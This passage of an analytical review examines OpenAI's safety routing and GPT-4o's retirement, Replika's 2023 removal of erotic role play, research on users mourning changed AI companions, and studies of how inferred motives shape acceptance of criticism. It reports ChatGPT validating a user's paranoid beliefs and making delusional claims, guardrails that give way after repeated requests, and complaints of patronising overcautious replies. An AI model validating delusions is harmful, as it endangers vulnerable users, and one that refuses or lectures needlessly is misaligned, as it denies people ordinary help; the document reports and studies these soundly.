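The safety case for routing starts with real harm. Just before OpenAI's announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man with a history of mental illness who killed his mother and himself. Soelberg had allegedly used ChatGPT to validate paranoid beliefs, as The American Bazaar recounts. The Journal also found dozens of cases, in 96,000 published chats, of ChatGPT making delusional or otherworldly claims to people who seemed to believe them. A more careful model could matter a great deal to someone in that state, who might also be the least likely to ask for one.

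OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on the default model, and reports that replies falling short of the desired behaviour had dropped by 65–80%. heise online's *ChatGPT* took this to mean that more than 20% of replies still fell short, which doesn't follow from a relative drop. If 10 in every 100 sensitive replies had been unsatisfactory before, 2 to 3.5 would be afterwards. OpenAI produced the figures itself, using its own definition of a good reply. They also concern the retrained model, so they can't show that switching models mid-conversation was necessary.

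In outside tests, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 improved between August and October. This makes it harder to dismiss the safety work as mere show, although it doesn't explain why OpenAI did it.

Eom and colleagues' interviewees shared a sense that companies designed guardrails more for appearances or liability than for users' wellbeing. Three of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* likewise believed that guardrails existed to free companies from liability. Lawsuits over chatbots make the liability motive credible. Eom and colleagues cite a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI after her son's suicide.

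One interviewee inferred from the guardrails' weakness that the companies wanted them to fail. A chatbot would refuse a request several times and then comply on the fifth attempt, and the interviewee thought the developers must know this. But replies are partly random, so even a well-meant guardrail can fail in this way. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The developers probably do know about the weakness, and they may deserve blame for leaving it in place, but that doesn't show that they wanted the guardrail to fail.

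It is hard to tell whether a company wants to protect users or avoid liability, because both motives usually lead to the same action. A company that feared only lawsuits would still try to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide, because people sue over that. The motives lead to different actions when caution lowers the company's legal risk but makes users' lives worse, as it might if a chatbot answered every sad remark with a hotline number. Evidence about whether such replies help people would therefore be a better guide to a company's priorities than its announcements are.

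A company can also have several motives at once. Its clinicians may want to prevent harm while its lawyers want to prevent lawsuits, and both may approve the same router. Evidence of any of these motives does not prove that the company wanted the patronising tone. OpenAI could have routed conversations to a safety model partly out of fear of being sued, without intending that model to sound condescending.

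OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", which may make it even harder for users to work out why ChatGPT's tone has changed. These are short notes about worrying moments in earlier conversations, and they can make ChatGPT more careful in a later one. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. But someone who had forgotten the earlier conversation would see a cautious reply to a harmless message, with nothing on the screen to explain it.

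### The charge of "corporate gaslighting"

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, the #keep4o advocacy campaign accused OpenAI of "corporate gaslighting on a global scale". Gaslighting means making people doubt their own perceptions or sanity. The accusation combines two complaints.

The first is that OpenAI encouraged people to treat GPT-4o as a companion and later called their attachment unhealthy. At the launch in May 2024, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant. OpenAI's message did change, and users who had taken the early marketing seriously had reason to resent being told they had a problem. But a company may become worried when it sees how people use its product, so the change doesn't by itself show that OpenAI planned to make users doubt themselves.

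The second complaint is that OpenAI secretly moved conversations to another model while its status page showed everything working normally. Users had noticed a real change before anyone at the company confirmed it. But "poor disclosure" describes this better than "gaslighting", because OpenAI had announced the practice in outline and, by the campaign's own timeline, Turley confirmed it within about two days of the first reports.

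The campaign's use of evidence calls for caution. Its release says that Altman called the rerouting "too restrictive", but Kirgis and colleagues quote him as saying "pretty restrictive", about ChatGPT generally. It also credits Lai with establishing a "neurological" form of bereavement, although Lai studied social media posts and took no brain measurements. In the campaign's survey of 604 people, 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid thought routing had made it harder or impossible to use. A survey run by campaigners can't establish how disabled users in general fared, but the result is a good reason for OpenAI to ask them.

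The campaign also points to contempt among OpenAI's staff. Wu documents that in November 2025 an employee who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. People who loved the model found this cruel. But Roon objected to how the model behaved, which favours the safety explanation over the financial one. This is also only one employee's opinion, so it doesn't establish why the company retired GPT-4o.

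## What follows for attachment, trust and protest

When a chatbot changes, some users grieve, some protest or leave, and many carry on as before. Researchers have studied these reactions most closely after the companion app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023 and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025. Both changes were deliberate, so users who said so were right and could be wrong only about the motive. The evidence comes from users of these chatbots, from companion users who imagined a change, and from older research on how people respond to lost freedom. There is good evidence that people can mourn a changed chatbot, but much less that believing the change was intentional makes them react more strongly.

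### Replika's removal of erotic role play

Replika offers an AI companion that can be a friend, mentor, partner or spouse, and paying subscribers could also exchange sexual messages with it. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. It threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without alerting them. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

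Users were reportedly unsure why this had happened or how long it would last. Many described feeling sexually rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Replika's parent company, Luka, let users who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, adds that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

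The Italian order explains why Luka acted, but not why the company removed the feature for adults in other countries. A subscriber elsewhere could accept that the regulator had pressured Luka and still suspect another motive.

### When a companion seems to be someone else

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the distress to "identity discontinuity", the perception that a changed chatbot is no longer the same individual. The idea comes from research on how people judge one another, which found that changes in someone's morality or personality make them seem like a different person more than changes in their memories do. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases show the same pattern. If this also holds for chatbots, users could feel that their companion has gone even if the company preserves every saved conversation.

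Users can perceive identity discontinuity without believing that anyone intended the change, for example if they think a bug destroyed their companion. They may also believe that the company deliberately restrained a companion that is still the same underneath.

The explanation assumes that users are already attached. In their first study, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 Replika users from Reddit and asked them about eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close friend, a close relative, a favourite app and their Replika. Participants rated support and satisfaction on 100-point scales, and showed how close they felt by choosing among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. On all three measures, Replika scored higher than a close friend and everything else except a close relative (p < .002 for each comparison). These users were an unusual group, who felt about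 as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that when the researchers put similar questions to ChatGPT users, those users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

In the second study, 120 users imagined that their Replika, a pet and several favourite products had ceased to exist. They rated their disappointment first, so that they wouldn't use the mourning questions to express mere annoyance.

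| Imagined loss | Mourning (100-point scale) | Disappointment (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Participants expected to mourn Replika 0.57 standard deviations more than a brand and 0.45 less than a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app (75.4) as at losing Replika, but to mourn the app less, which supports the idea that they saw the companion as more than a useful product. However, frequency of use explained more of the variation in expected mourning (17%) than the type of thing lost did (6%), so participants may partly have dreaded losing a daily habit. Replika's chief executive also helped post the survey in the company's official forums, which probably attracted loyal users. Participants were imagining a complete disappearance, which is more drastic than a change of manner.

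In their third study, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Replika forums from January and February 2023, and used software to classify their sentiment. Before the update, users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they wrote about 60 positive and 141 negative ones (d = 1.16). Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts in each period, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 of the posts the software had labelled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the Replika, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

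Two comparisons make it unlikely that the reaction was seasonal or that these users simply disliked updates. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023. The study still doesn't show how much of the reaction was to the changed personality rather than to the loss of a paid feature or the lack of warning. Posts per day also quadrupled, so the negative share may have risen partly because upset people who rarely posted before began posting more.

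Losing a paid feature would annoy customers whatever they thought about identity, so the fifth study tested improvements instead. In it, 302 users of AI companions imagined that the company had updated their app. Some imagined no change in the companion, some that it understood language and emotional context better, and others that it could talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

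| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity (100-point scale) | Mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better language | 45.7 (d = 1.18) | 21.4 (d = 0.36) |
| Thousands of other users, hundreds of other loves | 57.2 (d = 1.43) | 40.0 (d = 1.01) |

Each value of d compares an update with no change. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable but also said it seemed less like the same individual. Better language reduced this sense of sameness almost as much as the many love affairs did, but led to much less mourning. People can evidently feel that a companion has changed without grieving much, provided the change doesn't harm the relationship.

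De Freitas and colleagues also estimated how much of the mourning came from perceived discontinuity. For the improvement in language, the estimate was 14.9 points, although total mourning rose by only 7.5. This implies that something else about the improvement reduced mourning by about 7 points, perhaps the prospect of a more understanding companion. But the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to perceive discontinuity, and participants rated it on the same page as mourning. Expecting to grieve may have led some participants to say that the old companion was gone.

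In another of their experiments, mainly about the option of restoring an old version, people who imagined a companion turning cold also expected to mourn more. All these experiments measured reactions to imagined updates, and people may feel differently when a real companion changes.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, but many people had grown attached to GPT-4o. By Wu's count, it had been the default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but it removed GPT-4o for most users as soon as GPT-5 launched. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which was unlikely to amuse people who regarded the model as a friend.

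Within hours users were posting petitions and testimonials. Lai recounts that a student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman replied to the protesters on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and within days OpenAI restored 4o for paying users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. Users without the right kind of subscription still had no access. One of them, who had a team account, wrote about losing a companion called Solace.

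On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and added controls for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

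Users protested again. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Other users tried to build their own versions through the API, where OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would remain. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, so companions rebuilt this way may have behaved differently from the ones users had lost.

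### How the two losses compare

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), De Freitas and colleagues compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. The increase in percentage points was about twice as large for Replika, which people had joined to find a companion.

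The size of the Replika increase depends on the method. The daily counts in the 2024 paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38% after the same update, only half the increase in the other analysis. The two analyses probably classified posts differently. Both analyses show a clear increase, but the difference between Replika and ChatGPT is less certain.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based on words, not diagnoses, and don't show what share of all users became unwell. De Freitas adds that in both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner more often showed signs of poor mental health and wanted the old version back. People attached to ChatGPT may therefore react much like people attached to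 Replika, although fewer ChatGPT users are attached. Attached users may also have been lonelier or less well before the update, and the posts can't rule this out.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, tracking the language of Reddit users before and after 30 shutdowns, removals and restrictions at 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased when the disruptions began. Several of these increases were larger when a change removed or severely restricted what people did with their companions, and when the company gave little help with the transition. This fits the idea that people react to a damaged relationship, but the study did not measure whether users thought anyone had meant to damage it.

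### Attachment and trust afterwards

Some users realize how attached they had become to a model when it changes. A person interviewed by Eom and colleagues missed GPT-4o's warmth and called GPT-5 "horrible", but also named emotional dependence on ChatGPT as the biggest concern, adding, "I am not blind. I see that I am." A change can lead users to demand the old model back, to think about relying on it less, or, as with this person, to do both.

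People can also lose trust in the companion, the company or both. Another interviewee spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion on a different app after an update, and always feared afterwards that a platform might delete it. De Freitas suggests that such updates could produce anxious attachment, in which people seek more closeness and reassurance because support seems unreliable. If so, an update meant to reduce dependence could increase it in some users, but nobody appears to have followed users long enough to find out.

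Wu analysed 61,846 posts on X that used the #keep4o campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The most common theme was how OpenAI had responded and whether it deserved trust (15.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify). This describes the protesters' concerns, but it doesn't show how much trust users in general had lost, or whether the protesters had trusted OpenAI in the first place.

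### Leaving or protesting

Lai and Wu both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", when dissatisfied customers leave, and "voice", when they stay and try to change things. Customers' loyalty affects which they choose. Research on online platforms suggests that protest becomes more likely when leaving is difficult and the company offers few other ways to be heard.

Leaving is especially hard for someone who believes that a companion exists only in one model. Lai quotes one user: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If this is true, no other chatbot can replace Rui, so the user's remaining hope is to persuade OpenAI. Users who think a companion consists of its memories and character can try to take it elsewhere, as many people did when Soulmate closed.

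The #keep4o posts fit this explanation. In Wu's collection, only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or moving to them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted continued access to GPT-4o, and 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. Wu has so far tested the reliability of only part of the classification, so small differences between categories mean little. The low share of posts about alternatives doesn't show that few people left, because people who quietly moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o.

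Some users combined the two responses. Replika users who asked for refunds were threatening to leave while still making demands of the company. Those who rebuilt GPT-4o through the API left the ChatGPT app but remained OpenAI's customers.

### Coercion and reactance

People also respond to the way a change happens. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when someone threatens a freedom people believe they have, they feel an urge to resist and to restore that freedom, which he called "reactance". It can make the lost option more attractive and lead people to complain, look for workarounds or recruit others. The theory implies that a ChatGPT user who regularly chose GPT-4o from the menu should feel more reactance than one who never opened the menu, even if both prefer the old tone.

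Lai looked for signs of reactance in 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X under #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found that about 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or similar tasks. Some expressed both. Lai then used word lists to sort the posts by how strongly they described a loss of choice, and to detect two kinds of protest. Words such as "consent" and "democracy" marked rights-based protest, and words such as "grief", "friend" and "betrayal" marked relational protest.

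| Language about lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit, such as "no option" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts with coercive language were more than three times as likely to include rights-based protest, but no more likely to include relational protest. This is roughly what reactance theory would predict, because it concerns lost freedom rather than lost companionship. More surprisingly, posts that explicitly described a lack of choice contained no more rights-based protest than the rest. Perhaps people react only once a restriction feels imposed, or perhaps those who write "forced" use stronger political language in general.

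The 51.6% is 16 posts out of 31. If 31 people had written those posts independently, the plausible range would be about 35% to 68%. The real range is wider because the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of all posts in the collection.

The word lists create further problems. Lai's examples of coercive language include "removed without consent", and "consent" is also an example of rights-based language, so one phrase might count as both. The lists also missed most of the relevant posts. Human readers found about 341 posts describing an explicit or coercive loss of choice. The lists flagged 72, and the readers agreed with about 42 of those, so roughly 300 of the 341 were in the group with "little or none". Lai therefore calls the apparent threshold suggestive and describes the results as associations.

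### Users who welcomed the change or did not care

Even in the month after GPT-5's release, only a third of the posts on the ChatGPT forums were negative. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found in their Reddit study that the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 points around the release, while the negative share rose by 10.3, so much of the rise in criticism was matched by a fall in the share of neutral posts. Complaints about removed features declined sharply after GPT-5.1 was released, although the researchers saw this more as anger subsiding than as enthusiasm.

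*The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 comparison of Japanese and English comments, shows how much individual reactions varied. A Japanese user reported crying all morning and asked to have the earlier model back. An English-speaking user reviewed GPT-5 as a product, finding its performance uneven but sometimes better than its predecessor's. The paper chose these comments for clarity, so they can't show how common each reaction was. *Large Language Lovers* found that some people with AI companions also welcomed GPT-5.

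The largest group is probably people who never wrote anything. OpenAI's 0.1% figure shows that few people were still choosing GPT-4o by January 2026, but many users had no access to it, and others may have missed it without paying to get it back. Except where a companion disappeared or became inaccessible, Do and colleagues included only events with a documented negative reaction, so they left out changes that nobody minded. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit's heavy users probably react more extremely than the average person. Surveys of randomly chosen users before and after an update would show how large that difference is.

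### Whether belief in intent makes the difference

The Replika and GPT-4o cases are poor tests of whether belief in intent matters, because both changes were plainly deliberate. But a deliberate change isn't enough to cause a backlash. Replika's June 2023 update was also deliberate, and the share of negative posts fell after it. People also don't need to suspect ill will to feel some loss. Participants who imagined a companion whose language had improved had little reason to think the company wished them harm, but they still expected to mourn slightly more than those who imagined no change. Everyone in that experiment was told that the company had updated the app, so the difference came from what they imagined happening to the companion. The researchers didn't ask what participants thought the company had intended.

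Intent is more likely to matter for protest, because a demand has to be addressed to someone. Of the 598 replies in Lai's collection, 231 went to Altman and 60 to OpenAI. Lai also cites experiments in which people resisted a constraint more when it was imposed through an open, coercive threat than when it arose passively. That research concerns threats from other people, but it suggests that users would protest more if OpenAI took a model away than if the model were lost in a technical failure.

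Lai's measures can't confirm this. A user who writes "forced" thinks that OpenAI imposed the change, but may believe it did so to save money, to protect people or without much thought. The list for relational protest also combines grief with betrayal, though only betrayal requires someone to blame. If belief in intent matters, it should be linked more strongly to betrayal than to grief, and counting the two separately would have given a first indication of whether it is.

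Belief in hurtful intent and protest could be strongly linked even if neither causes the other, because attachment could make both more likely. For example, a platform might have 200 strongly attached users and 800 casual ones. Among the attached users, 60% think a change was meant to hurt them and 50% protest. Among the casual users, 20% think so and 5% protest. If belief has no effect on protest within either group, 24% of all believers still protest, compared with 10% of everyone else, because more of the believers are strongly attached. The link that Poonsiriwong and colleagues observed between blaming the platform and trying to rescue a companion might have a similar explanation.

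The influence could also run the other way. A person who joins a campaign out of grief will read many posts about the company's motives, and may end up certain of a plan they did not suspect at first. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give similar users the same change but explain it differently, such as by calling it a fault, a side effect or a deliberate decision. If identity discontinuity causes the grief, the explanation should affect people's anger much more than their grief.

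## How inferred motives affect the acceptance of bad news

Someone can be furious with a company and still believe what its chatbot tells them. A programmer who misses GPT-4o may dislike its replacement and still fix the bug it points out. Anger and grief therefore don't reliably predict how people respond to unwelcome feedback (criticism, correction or disagreement).

People's beliefs about a speaker's motives may better predict whether they accept bad news. In the proposed sequence, a person hears the news, infers why the speaker gave it, judges the speaker's credibility from that, and then uses or discards the message. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence on people who lost small bets, and on employees, students and customers, but not on users of a chatbot whose personality had changed.

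### How far advice moves someone

In some experiments people make an estimate, hear someone else's and then revise their own. Researchers can then calculate the "weight of advice", the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman who plans to open a shop expects 1,000 customers in her first year. Her chatbot estimates 200, and she lowers her own figure to 760. She has moved 240 of the 800 customers between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 240/800, or 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot, 1 if she had adopted its figure, and negative if she had moved the other way out of defiance, say to 1,100. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to move, since the shop might turn out to have 950 customers.

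Her view of the chatbot's motives can affect how far she revises her estimate. Suppose she would move halfway towards an honest estimate, from 1,000 to 600, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this one is honest. Otherwise, she suspects, the company has told its chatbot to discourage everybody, and she can learn nothing from the figure. Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 1,000, or 760. If a forum thread then persuades her that the chance of honesty is only 20%, the average rises to 920, and the weight of advice falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

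A suspected motive justifies discounting a low figure only if it would have produced a low figure whatever the truth was. If a user thinks the company made its chatbot terse to save money, that gives her no reason to doubt the figure, even if she dislikes the tone.

The measure requires numerical estimates, but research on motives has mostly used other outcomes, such as whether people like the speaker, say they accept the criticism, revise their work or buy the product. One of these can change without the others, so it matters which one a study measured.

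### People who only deliver the news

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who deliver bad news they did not cause. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat, and participants won an extra $2 depending on whether it was odd or even. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost found this colleague less likeable than winners did.

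*“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which people imagined going to hospital for a skin biopsy result. One nurse told them whether they had cancer, and another was there to schedule their next appointment. When the news was bad, participants liked the first nurse less but not the second, so a bad mood that affected their view of everyone can't explain the result. Another experiment distinguished the effect from people's reaction to information they merely disagree with.

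John and colleagues think that people dislike the bearer of bad news partly because they want to make sense of chance events. In their experiments, bad news activated this desire, which made people dislike the messenger more. People also disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. In one scenario, an airport employee announced a three-hour delay. Some participants read that flights would still leave in the scheduled order, and others read that another plane had been given their flight's slot. The second group liked the employee less, although the delay was just as long.

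Participants even suspected messengers of wanting the bad outcome. In one experiment, people could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline of the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. When a researcher told participants they had guessed wrong, they tended to think she had hoped they would, though she had no influence over the newspaper. Morewedge's gamblers made a similar mistake when they lost.

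A correlation between dislike and suspicion can't show which came first, since people might dislike the messenger and then invent a bad motive. The last two experiments therefore varied the messenger's motives separately from the news. When participants learned that a messenger with bad news meant well, they disliked the messenger less.

These findings don't show that people rejected the message. Those who lost the draw had no reason to doubt the number, and a patient who dislikes a nurse may still book the operation. John and colleagues do worry that people will miss out on help because they don't like taking advice from someone they dislike. In one of their experiments, people also considered bearers of bad news less competent, which is closer to a judgement of credibility but doesn't show that they ignored the news.

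A chatbot is sometimes only the messenger for bad news, as when it tells a user that she has reached her usage limit or that the company will retire a model next month. When it tells her that her novel drags, the judgment is its own, and she is like a writer facing a critic.

### Criticism at work

In *When is Criticism Not Constructive?* (working paper 1998, final version 2001), Leung, Su and Morris noted that performance fell in more than 30% of studies of feedback. They suspected that criticism often shifts people's attention from the task to the critic.

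In the first study, 262 business students in the United States and Hong Kong imagined being managers at a clothing company and presenting product ideas to the marketing director. In one version, the director interrupted and made fun of the ideas. In the other, he listened carefully and was respectful and supportive, though he still disliked the ideas. In both versions he listed reasons why nobody would buy the product, so the versions differed more in his manner than in the substance of his feedback.

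Students who read the respectful version were less likely to attribute the criticism to the director's character, such as arrogance or insecurity, and more likely to attribute it to flaws in their ideas. This held in both places, whether the criticism was public or private and whether the director was very senior or recently promoted. The director's manner affected what students thought of his character more than twice as much as it affected whether they accepted the criticism.

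The second study dealt with real criticism. Leung and colleagues approached people in parks and on ferries in Hong Kong, and 189 of them recalled a recent occasion when a superior had criticised them harshly. A statistical model of their answers supported most of the proposed path:

1. People who had been treated with less respect were more likely to blame the criticism on the superior's bad character.
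2. Those who blamed the superior's character were less likely to accept that their own work had been poor.
3. Those who didn't accept this made less effort to improve.

Disrespect had no additional effect on acceptance once the analysis controlled for how employees judged the boss's character. Leung and colleagues explain this with Kelley's discounting principle. If the boss is the kind of person who belittles everyone, an employee can explain the criticism without assuming their own work was poor.

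People also accepted criticism less when they thought the superior had reached it unfairly, for instance without gathering the facts or listening to their side. This was separate from the effect of the superior's manners, so a chatbot that has turned cold might still persuade users by quoting the sentence it objects to and explaining what is wrong with it. The study can't show that this would work for software, however.

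The three steps may not happen in the order listed. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, about an event they remembered, so someone who rejected the criticism immediately may have later come to remember the boss as arrogant. The questions were also about the boss's character, which differs from motive, because an arrogant boss can sincerely want an employee to improve. Wu and Leung (2000), in *Negative Feedback and Responses from Subordinates*, asked about motive more directly. In their survey of 248 employees at two joint ventures in China, those who thought a superior's criticism was meant to benefit them responded positively.

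### Criticism that explains itself

Some people have good reason to wonder why a critic is being harsh. In *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), Black and White undergraduates wrote an essay and received detailed, mostly negative comments from a White reviewer. A Black student in this position has to consider whether the comments reflect the essay or the reviewer's prejudice.

Some students received only the comments, and others also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style. A third group read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer biased when the comments came alone, and somewhat more likely when praise came with them. This difference disappeared among students who read the message about standards and ability.

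A second experiment separated the two parts of that message. Mentioning high standards was enough to remove the difference between Black and White students in how much bias they suspected, but Black students were still less motivated unless the reviewer also expressed confidence in them. Removing the suspicion of a bad motive therefore didn't by itself make people want to act on the criticism.

Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, used the method in schools. They argue that students who mistrust a teacher may read criticism as a sign of indifference, dislike or bias, and dismiss it. They then see bias confirmed and trust the teacher even less the next time. *African American Students May Improve Grades if Teachers Convey High Standards* (University of Texas at Austin, 2013) describes how 44 seventh-grade students in Connecticut wrote essays about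 a personal hero and received their teachers' comments with a handwritten note. Half of the notes said that the teacher had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The rest said only that the comments were feedback on the paper.

Among the African American students, 71% of those who received the note about high expectations revised their essays, compared with 17% of those who did not. Revision is better evidence of acceptance than any rating of the teacher, because students had to act on the criticism. But there were only 22 African American students, so the true difference could be much smaller. In a second study, the same kind of note improved students' final drafts, especially among African American students who mistrusted their school.

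*Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, a later study of 94 undergraduates, did not replicate the effect. These students already trusted their university and instructors, so they may not have needed an explanation of why somebody was criticising them. The original study may also have overestimated the effect, as studies with small samples often do.

*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) traces the basic problem to the ambiguity of criticism. The teacher means it as a sign of respect, but the student hears "My teacher thinks I'm dumb." A user whose chatbot has just become blunter faces a similar ambiguity, although suspecting a company of saving money is very different from being a student who faces possible racial prejudice. The remedy, in which the teacher assures the student that they believe in them, may also transfer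 badly. A teacher who writes a note by hand has read the essay and knows the student, whereas a chatbot can give the same assurance to millions of people, and users who know this may give it little weight.

### Bad offers from a machine

Most people don't think of a machine as selfish, and this can make its bad news easier to take. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared how customers respond to offers from an AI and from a human. Its example of a worse-than-expected offer is a return Uber trip at three times the price of the trip downtown. Customers were more likely to accept a worse-than-expected offer from an AI than from a human, and were also more satisfied and more willing to use the company again. They responded more favourably to a human when the offer was better than expected.

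Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to perceived intentions. Customers saw an AI as neither greedy when it asked for too much nor kind when it asked for little, so they punished it less and gave it less credit. In WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*, Garvey explains that people in a negotiation try to work out what motivates the other side, but "just don't ascribe that to A.I."

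Customers thought a robot with a human body and face had stronger intentions than a more machinelike one, and they responded better to its generous offers. The same reasoning implies that a humanlike AI should lose some of the advantage AIs have in delivering bad offers.

Garvey and colleagues rightly call the customers' leniency a "blind spot", because the company profits from the tripled price whether a person or a program quotes it. People who complain about changed chatbots seem less likely to overlook this, since they suspect the company all the time.

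Other research has not found that AI has the same advantage in delivering bad news. Digital Journal reports on ten studies with more than 5,000 participants, led by Gizem Yalcin Williams at the University of Texas at Austin. People were happier to hear good news from a human than from an AI, but felt the same about bad news from either. Both teams found that an AI gets less credit for good news, but only Garvey and colleagues found that it gets less blame for bad news. The results may differ because Garvey and colleagues looked at purchases and satisfaction, while Williams was interested in how AI makes people feel about themselves.

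Criticism raises a further difficulty because accepting it requires believing it, while a customer can accept an offer without believing anything. A customer who wants to get home only has to decide whether the ride is worth the money, but someone who hears that their business plan won't work has to decide whether this is true. A speaker without selfish motives can still be wrong. A machine's apparent neutrality might make users less defensive without convincing them that it knows much about business.

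### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

A humanlike chatbot can also get poor ratings for reasons unrelated to its motives. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) had people imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. In the version meant to make them angry, the delivery had also been late and customer service had passed them from one person to another. They then chatted with either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", an assistant with a face who wrote "I". The conversation was otherwise the same, and it ended without a clear solution. Participants rated their satisfaction from one to five stars. A separate experiment used a sad version of the story.

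| Mood of the story | Plain chatbot | "Jamie" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Angry participants were less satisfied with Jamie than with the plain chatbot, while sad participants were more satisfied with Jamie. The difference in the neutral group was small enough to be due to chance.

Crolic and colleagues found a similar pattern in 461,689 real conversations with a telephone company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon portrait and a page about its likes and dislikes. They took a customer's use of the name as a sign of treating the chatbot like a person. Using the name was associated with lower satisfaction among customers who used angry words, but had no clear association with satisfaction among the rest. The result was borderline (p = .05), and customers had rated only 7.5% of the conversations.

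Crolic and colleagues argue that people expected more from a humanlike chatbot and were disappointed when it fell short, and that angry people, who are quicker to blame and punish, reacted badly. The humanlike design didn't affect how angry people saw the company if the chatbot solved their problem. In another experiment, the design did no harm when people expected less of the chatbot from the start. The disappointment explanation doesn't require customers to think that the chatbot meant them harm.

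Garvey and Crolic both found risks in making a machine seem human, but their results don't confirm each other's explanations. In Garvey's explanation the customer thinks "it wants my money", and in Crolic's the customer thinks "it should have been able to fix this". A user whose chatbot has changed could have either thought. The difference between anger and sadness may matter too. A user mourning an old companion might take criticism best from a warm, humanlike chatbot, while one angry at the company might prefer a plain tool, though this is a guess based on a story about a camera.

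### The same feedback under different labels

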